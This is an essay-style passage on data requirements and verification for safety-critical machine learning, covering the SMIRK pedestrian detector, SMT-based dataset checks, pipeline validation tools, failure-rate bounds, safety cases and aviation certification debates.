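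SMIRK's own data would fail a requirement that each dataset include every pedestrian type. The simulator offers eight pedestrian figures, including only one child and one road worker. To keep the datasets independent, the team assigned each figure to a single set, and put the child and the road worker in the final verification data. The three sets together include every type, which satisfies SMIRK's written requirement, but the training set has no child or road worker. Moving the child to the training set would leave none for verification, so the team would need a second child figure to include one in each.

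The program also has to count only images that show a pedestrian. SMIRK's scripts start each pedestrian 5 metres from the edge of the road. At a distance of 10 metres, the camera sees only about 4 metres to each side, so a pedestrian who starts at that distance is out of view at first. A program that used the starting distances could therefore count images of an empty road.

The equal intervals are also questionable, because a pedestrian's height in the image halves between 10 and 20 metres but shrinks by only a tenth between 90 and 100. A camera engineer might prefer narrower intervals close to the car.

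### Letting a solver decide

Counting programs are simple, but engineers have to write a new one for each kind of property. López, Labonne and Poletti (2021), in *Toward Formal Data Set Verification for Building Effective Machine Learning Models*, present a more general method, developed at Airbus:

1. A tool turns the dataset into a long formula that states every value. For a set of ten records with two features each, it begins with m = 10 and n = 2 and continues with facts such as D[0][0] = 0.051267 and, for the first label, O[0] = 1.
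2. An engineer writes the desired property as a formula that uses the same symbols.
3. The tool joins the two formulas with "and" and passes them to Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. This is a program that looks for values that make a formula true, or proves that there are none.
4. If such values exist, the dataset has the property. If none exist, it does not. The solver can also return "unknown".

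One of their example properties is class balance, which requires every label to occur at least

m / (βl)

times, where l is the number of different labels and β is a tolerance that the user chooses. In their ten-record example, one label occurs eight times and two others occur once each. If β is 2, every label needs at least 1.67 records, so the dataset fails. If β is 4, the minimum is 0.83 and it passes.

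López and colleagues tested four properties on up to 120 records, and the checks took at most about 0.15 seconds on an ordinary computer. But for one property, the distance definition of completeness, the solver always returned "unknown". This definition allows no large gaps between records, so it concerns infinitely many possible points as well as the recorded ones. It also needs limits on the input space, because otherwise any finite dataset fails.

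The solver checks the formula as written, even if it doesn't match what the engineer intended. Another of the four properties is that every value lies between −1 and 1. In D[i][j], i indexes the record and j the feature. The published formula swaps their limits, so i stops at the number of features and j at the number of records. With ten records and two features, the formula covers only the first two records, so a value of 50 in the third would pass. It also covers features that don't exist, whose values the solver can choose freely. A team can catch such mistakes by first running each check on datasets that the check should reject.

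Park, Geißler and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Model, Verify the Data*, tested the method on 1,000 real credit records and up to 40,000 real records from a bank's marketing campaign. In 22 experiments, they varied the property, how it was written and how the data was stored.

Checking time depended heavily on how the formula was written. For class balance on 1,000 credit records, a formula that counted labels recursively took 103 seconds, while one that wrote out the condition for each record took 0.05 seconds. On the bank data, the recursive formula exceeded the ten-minute limit at 10,000 records and above, while the other took 0.4 seconds for 40,000. Storing only the relevant column also reduced the time to check a range of values in 40,000 records from 256 seconds to 13.

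The property about gaps between records remained difficult to check, even for a single feature. The solver took 0.6 seconds for 500 records, 586 seconds for 600 and 251 seconds for 700. Squaring the distances to remove square roots, and storing one column, made the check possible for 40,000 records, although the times were still irregular.

An ordinary program can do most of this faster. It can check for gaps in one feature by sorting the values and finding the largest difference between neighbours. The solver's time for the range check roughly quadrupled when the number of records doubled from 20,000 to 40,000. At that rate, checking one column of the 1.97 million VerticalCAS rows would take almost nine hours, while a simple loop takes seconds.

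A solver is more useful before any data are collected, when it could prove that requirements conflict. López and colleagues require the properties to be compatible, meaning that at least one possible dataset has them all. Suppose rainy nights make up 10% of the target distribution. One requirement sets a minimum of 20% rainy nights, and another allows a total variation distance of at most 5 points from the target. No dataset can satisfy both, because 20% rainy nights would put the distance at 10 points or more.

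### Templates, goal models and annotation requirements

Most people who know what the data should contain don't write formal logic, so structured-language templates give them sentences with blanks to fill in. A typical pattern in EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, is "When [trigger], the [system] shall [response]". Rupp's template is similar but also allows "should" and "may". Volere adds fields for the reason behind a requirement, its test and its dependencies. Templates make requirements easier to read and compare, but they don't ensure that software can check them. For example, "When the team releases the training set, it shall contain sufficient pedestrians" fits the EARS pattern but leaves "sufficient" undefined.

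In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) took ten model cards and ten datasheets, which document published models and datasets, and marked every sentence relevant to requirements. On average, 83% of the sentences in the model cards and 88% in the datasheets were relevant. One researcher then rewrote these sentences in each notation, and two others checked samples.

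EARS captured between 37% and 79% of the relevant sentences in each document, and Rupp's template captured between 41% and 80%. All of them fit into Volere, but between 26% and 77% fit as background facts rather than requirements. Known limitations were especially hard to express in EARS and Rupp's template. For example, if a model card reports tests only in English, "the model shall be tested in several languages" states the opposite of what happened. The researchers deliberately chose good documents, so typical ones would probably yield fewer requirements.

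A more basic problem is that datasheets describe what a dataset already contains, so any accurately described dataset meets requirements taken from its own datasheet. For example, one extracted requirement was that board-certified radiologists shall have labelled the test set, which they had. Extraction is useful for comparing a supplier's dataset with requirements from a hazard analysis, but it can't replace that analysis.

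Goal models keep the link to the hazard. They separate domain assumptions D, the specification S of the system and the stakeholders' requirements R, and engineers then try to show that

D, S ⊨ R,

meaning that if the assumptions hold and the system meets its specification, the requirements are satisfied. The assumption that the pilot reacts immediately, for example, would appear in D for VerticalCAS, where a reviewer could challenge it.

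In *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues use failures in simulation to find wrong or missing assumptions. They tested an automatic braking system that often failed to detect children, and recorded "pedestrian size too small" as an obstacle to the goal of detecting every pedestrian. They then trained the network on 1,000 extra labelled examples of children. In scenarios where the car had always hit the child, the collision rate fell to 0% in ordinary weather. Retraining with only 50 examples of failures made almost no difference. Without retraining, braking gently when confidence was low reduced child collisions to 2 in 25 runs.

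These results give some support for requiring hundreds of child examples, at least for that network. They don't show that the team needed a goal model to discover this, and Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the goal model's effect from the effect of retraining. The evidence for fog is also weak, because the original test used five runs for each type of pedestrian. Even five successes would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

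Labels need their own requirements because annotators make many small decisions when, for example, they draw boxes around pedestrians. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) proposes two documents. The first is a "negotiation card", in which the customer and the annotation company agree on the purpose, operating context, legal limits, tools, quality checks and control of the instructions. The second contains rules of the form "When [stimulus], in [context], the annotator shall [action], with [constraint]", each with a reason, an acceptance criterion and a picture.

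In their example, an urban braking system must distinguish pedestrians from riders. One rule tells annotators to ignore a person's reflection in a shop window, because the system might otherwise brake for it. The card requires at least 10% of road users to be wheelchair users, 15% e-scooter riders and 5% children. A program can check these shares once the data is labelled. The quotas are meant to include people whom datasets often miss, so meeting them doesn't make the dataset representative of a real street.

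The researchers evaluated DARS against 18 types of annotation error with 44 root causes. They judged that the card addresses 29 of the causes and the individual rules address 18, with some overlap. This suggests that many errors begin with poor agreement between companies rather than careless annotators. But no annotators used DARS in the evaluation, so the researchers don't yet know whether it reduces errors. Several rules also have the acceptance criterion "Verified during data review", so a person must decide whether they are met.

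### Checks in data pipelines

Companies already check each new batch of data automatically, with tools such as Amazon's Deequ and Google's TensorFlow Data Validation. A typical rule for VerticalCAS might require at least 99% of rows with less than 26 seconds remaining to contain the ownship's vertical rate. If a batch breaks a rule, the tool rejects it before training.

With suitable templates, people who don't program can write many of these rules. In *A Model-Driven Pipeline for Data Quality Specification and Operationalization*, Kesper, Matoni and Hofmann (2026) started with 55 requirements that the German Digital Library had written for museum and archive data. Ten were out of scope, including two that nobody could test. The other 45 became 74 precise requirements, because one sentence often contained several conditions. Data engineers built 16 templates, enough to turn 69 of the 74 into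 working checks. These checks found 245 problems in 25 files. The remaining five requirements needed comparisons across files or an understanding of the text. In a small trial, all eight domain experts wrote two checks correctly. Most museum requirements concern single fields, so the success rate would probably be lower for properties such as representativeness.

Tools can also suggest rules from a sample of data, but this is risky if the sample has gaps. In the VerticalCAS database the intruder always flies level, so a tool might suggest that its vertical rate must be zero. The pipeline would then reject data on the climbing and descending intruders that the dataset lacks.

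In *PrismaDV*, Chen, Phani and Schelter (2026) address a related weakness by having a language model read both the data and the program that will use them. They compared their system with existing tools on two benchmarks, one with 63 good and 63 bad batches of data and the other with 827 safe and 673 harmful combinations of a program and a batch. In the table, "GPT-5 prompt" means a single request with two worked examples.

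| Method | Good rejected, first benchmark | Bad accepted, first benchmark | Good rejected, second benchmark | Bad accepted, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 30% | 57% | 84% | 17% |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | 49% | 49% | 57% | 32% |
| GPT-5 prompt | 43% | 14% | 77% | 9% |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 3% | 24% | 14% | 45% |

PrismaDV has the best F1 score on both benchmarks, but the published scores count correctly accepted batches as the true positives. On the second benchmark, it accepted almost half of the harmful batches. That could suit a business that wants few interruptions, but a safety team would probably tolerate more false alarms to catch more harmful batches. Newer language models might both miss fewer harmful batches and raise fewer false alarms.

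Generated rules also need sorting. In *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance* (2026), only 9 of 25 tests from a language model added useful coverage. Four were duplicates and 12 contributed nothing. Glock (2026), in *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs*, filters out generated rules that don't run, are wrong, apply too narrowly or repeat others. Generating rules and then filtering them is a good way to find ones that experts have overlooked, as long as someone still derives the main requirements from the hazards.

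### Exact checks, statistical checks and expert approval

Inspection, inference and outside evidence each need their own kind of check.

| Kind of check | Suitable properties | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | values within range; enough records in every cell; no flight in two sets; labels equal to the score table; quotas | pass or fail |
| Statistical | label error rate; distance between the source and the target distribution; failure rate; drift | pass, fail or too few data |
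| Expert approval | complete operating domain; sensible labelling instructions; credible target distribution; suitable tolerances | a signed decision with reasons |

An exact check depends on accurate recorded values. If a distance label is wrong, the pedestrian formula counts the crossing in the wrong interval. A full check of that requirement therefore includes an exact count of crossings, an estimate of the error in the distance labels based on a sample, and an expert's judgment of whether eight simulated figures are a reasonable stand-in for real pedestrians.

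*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) defines a statistical check as sound at level δ if it accepts an unacceptable system with probability at most δ. The template's upper bound already meets this condition, but comparing a sample average with the limit does not. In the DARS example, annotators must find more than 99% of road users, and the quality team audits 100 of the 1,000 images delivered each week. If those images show 100 road users and the annotators missed none, the 3/n rule still allows a miss rate of up to 3%, so the program should return "too few data" instead of "pass".

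Software can check that a named person approved this version of the dataset and gave reasons, but it can't make the expert's decision. If the approval record includes the file's cryptographic hash, the approval lapses when someone changes the file.

### Do exact numbers hide arbitrary choices?

A formula can make an arbitrary number look like an engineering result. SMIRK's network must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%. The team took this figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then confirmed that SMIRK could achieve it, which doesn't show that 93% is safe enough. The team also decided, after a discussion, that a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. Once such numbers are in the code, someone who sees a check pass can't tell from the result where they came from.

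Testing the software more thoroughly doesn't show whether a limit is correct. In a worked case on driving data, Abbaspour and colleagues test values right at a 70% limit to make sure the program isn't off by 0.1. This test is worth running, but the program would pass it even if the limit should have been 50%.

Defenders of formal requirements reply that a reviewer can challenge a number more easily than a word like "sufficient". For example, SMIRK's two distance limits look equally authoritative in the formula, but simple arithmetic shows that one is easier to justify. A car at its top speed of 70 km/h and a pedestrian running towards it at 15 km/h close a gap of 94 metres in 4 seconds, so the upper limit of 100 metres is reasonable. The lower limit of 10 metres is harder to defend, because even a slow car can hit someone who steps out 5 metres ahead.

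The reply is convincing if somebody reviews the numbers and can trace where they came from. The swapped limits in the Airbus formula were open to inspection but were still published. Readers can criticize SMIRK's choices largely because the team recorded its reasons. A project should therefore store each threshold with its source, the person responsible and the reason for it, including any derivation from an acceptable level of risk.

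The program should also report by how much the dataset passed or failed. In the class-balance example, the dataset passes if β is at least 3.33. If the requirement sets β at 3.4, a reviewer should ask whether the team chose that value before or after counting the labels.

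## Whether data properties can support a safety claim

A team that has checked its data usually wants to conclude that its component is safe enough to use. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses the pedestrian in 100 of 100,000 test images. The team might argue as follows:

- The written operating domain describes the conditions of real use.
- The test images represent those conditions.
- Their labels are correct.
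- They are independent of the training data and of each other.
- There are enough of them.
- Therefore, the detector's failure rate in use is below a stated limit.

### Objections to the premises

The written domain may not match real use, or may become outdated. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a stop-sign detector for German roads. The car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. The National Academies add that new kinds of vehicle can appear even within the domain. A car could switch off self-driving outside the domain, but if fog is outside the domain and the car relies on machine learning to recognise it, the car will sometimes miss it.

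Representativeness is hard to establish because nobody can perfectly describe the distribution of inputs to a system as complex as a self-driving car (Burton, 2022, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*). A medical system tested at a university hospital may also be used at one that mostly treats veterans or rural patients.

Label errors directly affect the measured failure rate. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which three retinal specialists first labelled images by majority vote and then settled the labels together. The same model made 30% fewer errors when measured against the second set of labels.

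Independence can conflict with representativeness. Under AMLAS, developers don't see the final verification data, and the people who collect these data are asked to look for realistic ways to make the model fail. This is a good way to find faults, but deliberately difficult cases don't follow the operating distribution, so the model's failure rate on them doesn't estimate its failure rate in use. The team also needs a randomly selected test set for that estimate.

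The objection about quantity is that demonstrating a low failure rate takes an enormous number of tests, as the 3/n rule shows. More tests reduce only the error due to chance, not the error from wrong labels or a mismatched distribution.

None of the premises has to hold perfectly. If the team can bound how far each one is from the truth, it can add these bounds to the measured failure rate.

### A bound on the failure rate in use

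Let each input have a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a missed pedestrian and 0 otherwise. Let R̂ be the average loss on the n test records, computed from their recorded labels. The bound on the average loss in use follows in four steps.

1. **Sampling.** If the test records are independent draws from their source, Hoeffding's inequality puts the source's average loss at no more than R̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), with confidence 1 − δ.
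2. **Labels.** Correcting a wrong label changes the loss on that record by at most 1. If a share e of the source's labels is wrong, correcting them all adds at most e.
3. **Mismatch.** The total variation distance TV limits how much the probability of any group of cases can differ, including the cases on which the detector fails. Moving from the test source to real operation inside the domain therefore adds at most TV.
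4. **Leaving the domain.** Nobody has tested the detector outside its domain, so the team assumes that it always fails there. If a share π of inputs in use falls outside, this adds at most π.

Together, these steps give

failure rate in use ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) + TV + e + π.

The table applies the bound to the pedestrian detector at 95% confidence. The last three values are invented.

| Term | Value | Share of total |
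|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | 0.001 | 3% |
| Sampling error, n = 100,000 | 0.0039 | 13% |
| Mismatch between test data and operation | 0.02 | 65% |
| Label error rate | 0.005 | 16% |
| Probability of leaving the domain | 0.001 | 3% |
| Total | 0.031 | 100% |

The detector missed 1 pedestrian in 1,000, but the team can claim only that it will miss no more than about 1 in 32 (0.031). Almost two-thirds of that bound comes from the mismatch. Testing more images would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would leave a bound of 0.027. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for any failure rate, with an exact calculation for 100 failures in 100,000 tests would lower the bound nearly as much as unlimited testing, because it cuts the sampling error from 0.0039 to about 0.0002.

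Sampling error becomes important if the images are not independent. If they came from 1,000 drives with 100 images each, and only the drives were independent, the sampling error would be 0.039 and the total 0.066.

The 95% confidence also applies only to the sampling step. The other three values are estimates, and if each of the four is an upper limit at 95% confidence, the confidence that all four hold is only guaranteed to be at least 80%. To reach 95% overall, the team can require 98.75% for each, which raises the sampling error to 0.0047.

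The mismatch term has a more serious weakness because the distance in step 3 is over complete inputs and their correct outputs, while engineers usually measure it over a few listed conditions, such as weather and time of day. The distance between complete images can be much larger. If a classifier can always tell simulated images from real ones, their total variation distance is 1 and the bound is useless, even if the simulator produces each type of weather exactly as often as it really occurs.

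The team can get a more useful result by assuming that, within each listed condition, the detector fails as often in use as it does in the test. Only the proportions of the conditions can then cause a mismatch, and the mismatch adds at most

TV × (highest failure rate in any condition − lowest failure rate in any condition).

If the detector fails on at most 1% of images in every condition, a distance of 0.02 adds at most 0.0002 instead of 0.02. The total falls to 0.011, and label errors become the largest term. This assumption is strong, since the test images of rainy nights must be as difficult as real rainy nights, but it is easier to defend than the claim that simulated and real images have the same distribution.

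### Setting tolerances from a target

The team can also work backwards from the highest acceptable failure rate, dividing it among the terms of the same sum and using each part as the tolerance for the corresponding data property. This shows that some tolerances are far too loose. With a tolerance of 10 points in total variation distance, as in the example of camera images in four conditions, the team could not claim a failure rate below 1 in 10 under the general bound.

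Kläs and colleagues calculate how many test images their stop-sign detector may miss and still meet a safety target. They require 99.99% confidence that the probability of it overlooking a stop sign without giving a warning is at most 0.002. If the car never leaves the domain, the detector must miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 test images. If the probability of leaving the domain is 0.0005, only about 0.0015 remains for failures inside it, and the limit falls to about 105 misses.

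Kläs and colleagues estimate the probability of leaving the domain from fleet data and from how often authorities change road signs. This probability rises over time, so the same test result supports the claim for only a limited period. Once the probability reaches 0.002, even a perfect test would not be enough. Their argument also includes label errors, but it starts from a representative test set and has no separate term for mismatched proportions, the largest term in the pedestrian example.

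The next table shows how much evidence each target requires at 95% overall confidence. The team assigns half the target to mismatch, a fifth each to test failures and wrong labels, and a tenth to leaving the domain. The numbers are minimums, which are enough only if there are no failures, no wrong labels and no departures from the domain, and the observed shares of the four conditions exactly match those in the test set.

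| Evidence | Target 1 in 100 | Target 1 in 1,000 | Target 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests without a failure | 2,200 | 22,000 | 220,000 |
| Rechecked labels | 2,200 | 22,000 | 220,000 |
| Observed uses, to limit departures from the domain | 4,400 | 44,000 | 440,000 |
| Observed uses, to limit mismatch | 140,000 | 14 million | 1.4 billion |

A target ten times stricter requires ten times as many tests, but a hundred times as many observations to limit the mismatch. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the team would need to observe the weather and time of day in 1.4 billion independently chosen uses, even with only four conditions.

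If the failure rate is below the limit in every condition, the average is also below the limit, however often each condition occurs. The team can therefore combine the parts of the target for test failures and mismatch, and show that each of the four conditions meets this combined limit. For a target of 1 in 1,000, this takes about 23,000 failure-free tests in total and removes the need for the 14 million observations. The tests within each condition must still be typical of real use.

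The National Academies recommend research in this direction. They propose datasets that divide a task into scenarios, to train a component whose risk stays below the limit across a range of possible proportions of those scenarios. This approach makes completeness more important than representativeness for a safety claim, at least when the team can list the conditions and test each one. The team can do this only partly for camera images, because many differences between images are not on any list.

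### From failures to harm

A low average failure rate can still hide a high risk. If qₛ is the share of situation s in operation, fₛ the failure rate there and hₛ the average harm from a failure, then

risk = Σ qₛ fₛ hₛ.

Suppose 90% of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen on slow streets and 10% on fast roads, where a miss does 50 times as much harm. One detector misses pedestrians only on fast roads, in 1% of encounters there. Another misses them only on slow streets, in 0.11% of encounters there. Both miss about 0.1% of pedestrians overall, but the first causes about 50 times as much harm.

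The bound can account for severity because it works for any loss between 0 and 1. The team could score a potentially fatal miss as 1 and a needless gentle slowdown as 0.01. This scoring lowers the measured average loss, but not the terms for mismatch, wrong labels and leaving the domain, which are calculated using the worst possible loss. To lower those terms too, the team has to show that the worst failures can't happen in the cases concerned.

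Harm also depends on how failures are grouped. Missing a pedestrian in one video frame rarely matters if the detector finds the person in the next. Burton therefore defines success for a pedestrian detector over a sequence of images. Two detectors can both have a 1% miss rate per frame but differ in how often they miss a pedestrian ten frames in a row. If the first detector's misses are independent, the chance is one in 10²⁰. If an unusual shadow makes the second miss 1% of pedestrians in every frame, the chance is 1%.

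Other parts of the system may catch a failure before it causes harm. If they catch a share c of the component's dangerous failures, the rate that remains is

failure rate × (1 − c).

Burton calls c the diagnostic coverage. If the camera's failure rate is 0.031 and a radar catches 90% of the pedestrians the camera misses, the remaining rate is 0.0031. But the team has to measure the 90% on pedestrians the camera misses, because a test on ordinary pedestrians would not show whether the radar does worse in the conditions where the camera fails. If the camera fails mostly in heavy rain, where the radar catches only half of the missed pedestrians, the remaining rate could be almost 0.016.

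Hawkins and colleagues let engineers set less demanding requirements for a learned component if a conventional backup or a person can compensate for its failures, but they warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. For example, a doctor who catches 90% of errors when reading scans alone may catch far fewer after seeing the machine's diagnosis.

Some newer methods estimate these effects separately for each situation. *CUBICS* (2026) uses field data to update the estimated failure probability in each situation, then weights the results by context to calculate the component's contribution to risk. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connects a drift monitor to a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with a probability for each link, so that the system can recalculate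 its risk and adapt when the inputs change. Both methods make better use of operational data than a single average does, but they still need reliable evidence of failures, which a system without labels may not provide.

### How safety cases use evidence about data

A safety case has to connect evidence about data to a hazard. AMLAS does this in six stages: defining the scope of the argument, deriving safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. Each stage produces part of a written argument and the evidence for it.

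The main claim of the data stage is that the development, internal test and verification data are all sufficient. One supporting claim is that meeting the data requirements makes it possible to train a model that satisfies its safety requirements. The other is that the data meet the data requirements. Hawkins and colleagues state that data alone can't guarantee a safe model, so the argument continues through training and verification.

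One example is a detector for 43 kinds of road sign across seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations. A check might find that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Under AMLAS, this gap doesn't automatically rule out the dataset. The team has to explain why the gap is not a problem for safety, and an assessor can challenge the explanation.

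AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk from the safety analysis of the whole system and assumes that engineers have correctly assigned safety requirements to the learned component. If engineers overlook children on bicycles in the system analysis, the car can be unsafe even when the data argument is flawless. AMLAS also leaves the team to decide how much a failure to meet a data requirement should reduce confidence in the model. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) applies the AMLAS patterns to automated valet parking and turns the argument into a form from which software can calculate confidence. The calculation makes the reasoning consistent, but its result depends on the confidence someone assigns to each piece of evidence.

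Burton starts from failures and traces their causes. A gap in the training data can be a *cause* that leads to an *insufficiency* in the model, such as a poor ability to recognise people in wheelchairs. When a person in a wheelchair appears, the insufficiency produces an *error*, a missed detection. The error becomes a *failure* only if later processing, such as a comparison with radar, doesn't correct it.

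Burton's framework groups the evidence into four categories:

- direct measurement of the failure rate
- tests of specific weaknesses, such as sensitivity to noise
- measures during operation, such as plausibility checks
- measures during design, including criteria for the training data

Requirements for training data belong to the last category, so meeting them doesn't by itself show that the system is safe. The team has to confirm their effect by testing the model. In Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector, for example, a balanced training set is a measure against missed pedestrians, and its metric is coverage of the operating domain. Inferring an acceptable failure rate from all this evidence remains a "leap of faith", which the team should make as small as possible.

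Burton's model explains better than AMLAS why a particular data property matters, because each property must block a path to a hazard. AMLAS is better at keeping the team from skipping a stage. A project can use both, and the failure-rate bound can supply numbers for the test-data part of the argument. The bound doesn't apply to the training data, whose effect can be seen only in the trained model's behavior.

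Assessors also need to look for reasons why the argument might be wrong. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide safety-case templates that list such reasons, called defeaters, beside possible remedies. If the data are not varied enough, the remedy is to add examples. If simulations are not realistic enough, they suggest combining simulations of different quality and running more focused trials. They list only further research as a remedy for the difficulty of comparing and combining performance metrics.

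Some premises need support throughout the system's life. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) includes runtime monitoring in an AMLAS-style argument to help keep design-time assumptions valid. A monitor can't ensure this by itself because it misses some changes, so the argument must also include its error rate.

### The dispute over evidence from data

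Regulators, engineers and researchers disagree about how much weight to give evidence about data. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the positions of the two main aviation authorities. EASA bases approval on "learning assurance", which means systematic work to find and correct errors in the data and the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and generalises well enough. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft industry standard puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished model.

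EASA's approach has a precedent in conventional software. Kläs and colleagues explain that safety standards don't set failure probabilities for software, because a program in the same state always gives the same output for the same input. Authorities instead approve software largely on evidence that engineers specified, wrote and tested it carefully. It would be inconsistent to reject evidence about data merely because it doesn't prove a failure rate, when authorities approve conventional software without such proof.

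But a careful process provides weaker evidence for a neural network than for conventional software. In conventional software, engineers can trace each part of the code to a requirement and measure how much of the code the tests have run. Nobody can trace a network's individual parameters to requirements, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can exercise every neuron, giving 100% coverage. Good data make a good network more likely, but engineers still have to test the network itself.

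The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the trained model: its precision, its behaviour inside and outside the domain, its expected error, the confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and data completeness. The inclusion of data completeness shows that the FAA doesn't reject evidence about data. It also needs such evidence, because the reliability of an estimate of expected error depends on the quality of the test data.

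The FAA has tried its approach on a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins described its data, training process and test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The function is at development assurance level D, the second lowest, because it only makes suggestions and the pilot decides. The case shows that authorities can approve a learned component without waiting for a complete new standard, but it provides little evidence about components that could cause a crash. The planned first release of the draft standard also covers only levels C and D, and its drafters have not agreed on guidance for A or B.

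Other engineers prefer an architecture that makes the network's errors harmless. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* does this for vertical collision avoidance with VCAS. The developers compare the networks with the original score table at every grid point and store each point where a network gives the wrong advisory. In operation, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the current state isn't on it. The networks are right at 97.8% of the points on average, so the list contains roughly 800,000 exceptions. Together they take up 223 MiB, compared with at least 4 GiB for the original table.

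The combined system always agrees with the table on the grid, even if the networks are poor, because a worse network only makes the list longer. The approach removes most of the terms from the failure-rate bound. There is no sampling error, because the developers test every point, and the proportions of the test data don't matter when the failure rate is zero everywhere. For this kind of component, the approach is much more convincing than any statistical claim.

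The "100% correct" guarantee covers only the grid points. Real altitudes and vertical rates fall between these points, and the system rounds them to the nearest one. Near the border between two advisories, rounding can change the advice, whereas the original system interpolates between scores. An earlier Safety Net for ACAS Xu used formal proofs that covered the space between points, but only for one value of τ and fixed aircraft speeds. Both versions also reproduce any mistakes in the table. Most importantly, the method needs a correct answer for every possible input, which doesn't exist for photographs.

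Critics doubt that data can demonstrate very low failure rates, and the pedestrian example supports them. Even if each test counted as a flight hour, a bound of 0.031 would be 31 million times higher than the one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours that aviation engineers aim for. Demonstrating that failure rate would require tolerances for mismatch and label errors too small for anyone to check. The National Academies conclude that learned components don't yet meet the standards for safety-critical systems, because the statistical assumptions behind the components give too little weight to rare events.

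Researchers have become less optimistic about general guarantees. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) suggested that learned components might eventually have better safety cases than conventional software, because generalisation bounds could give them failure probabilities. For large networks, however, these bounds are usually vacuous. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers and found no existing method for certifying machine-learning software. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) argues that guaranteeing no failures is infeasible in practice because the environment is uncertain. It aims instead for high confidence that the error rate in operation is below a small limit, which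 is the kind of claim the failure-rate bound supports.

The critics are right that a team can't use a dataset to show that catastrophic failures are as rare as one in a billion. Most of the evidence for a rate that low has to come from proofs, independent protections or a design in which the component's errors do little harm. For a component whose failures other parts of the system usually catch, a failure rate limit of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 may be enough, and teams can often collect the data to support it.

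Data checks are useful even when they can't establish a low failure rate, because refuting a safety claim takes much less evidence than supporting one. If the test set contains no rainy nights, the team has no test results for 10% of the camera system's expected use. An assessor can find that gap in seconds and reject the claim without knowing anything about the network.
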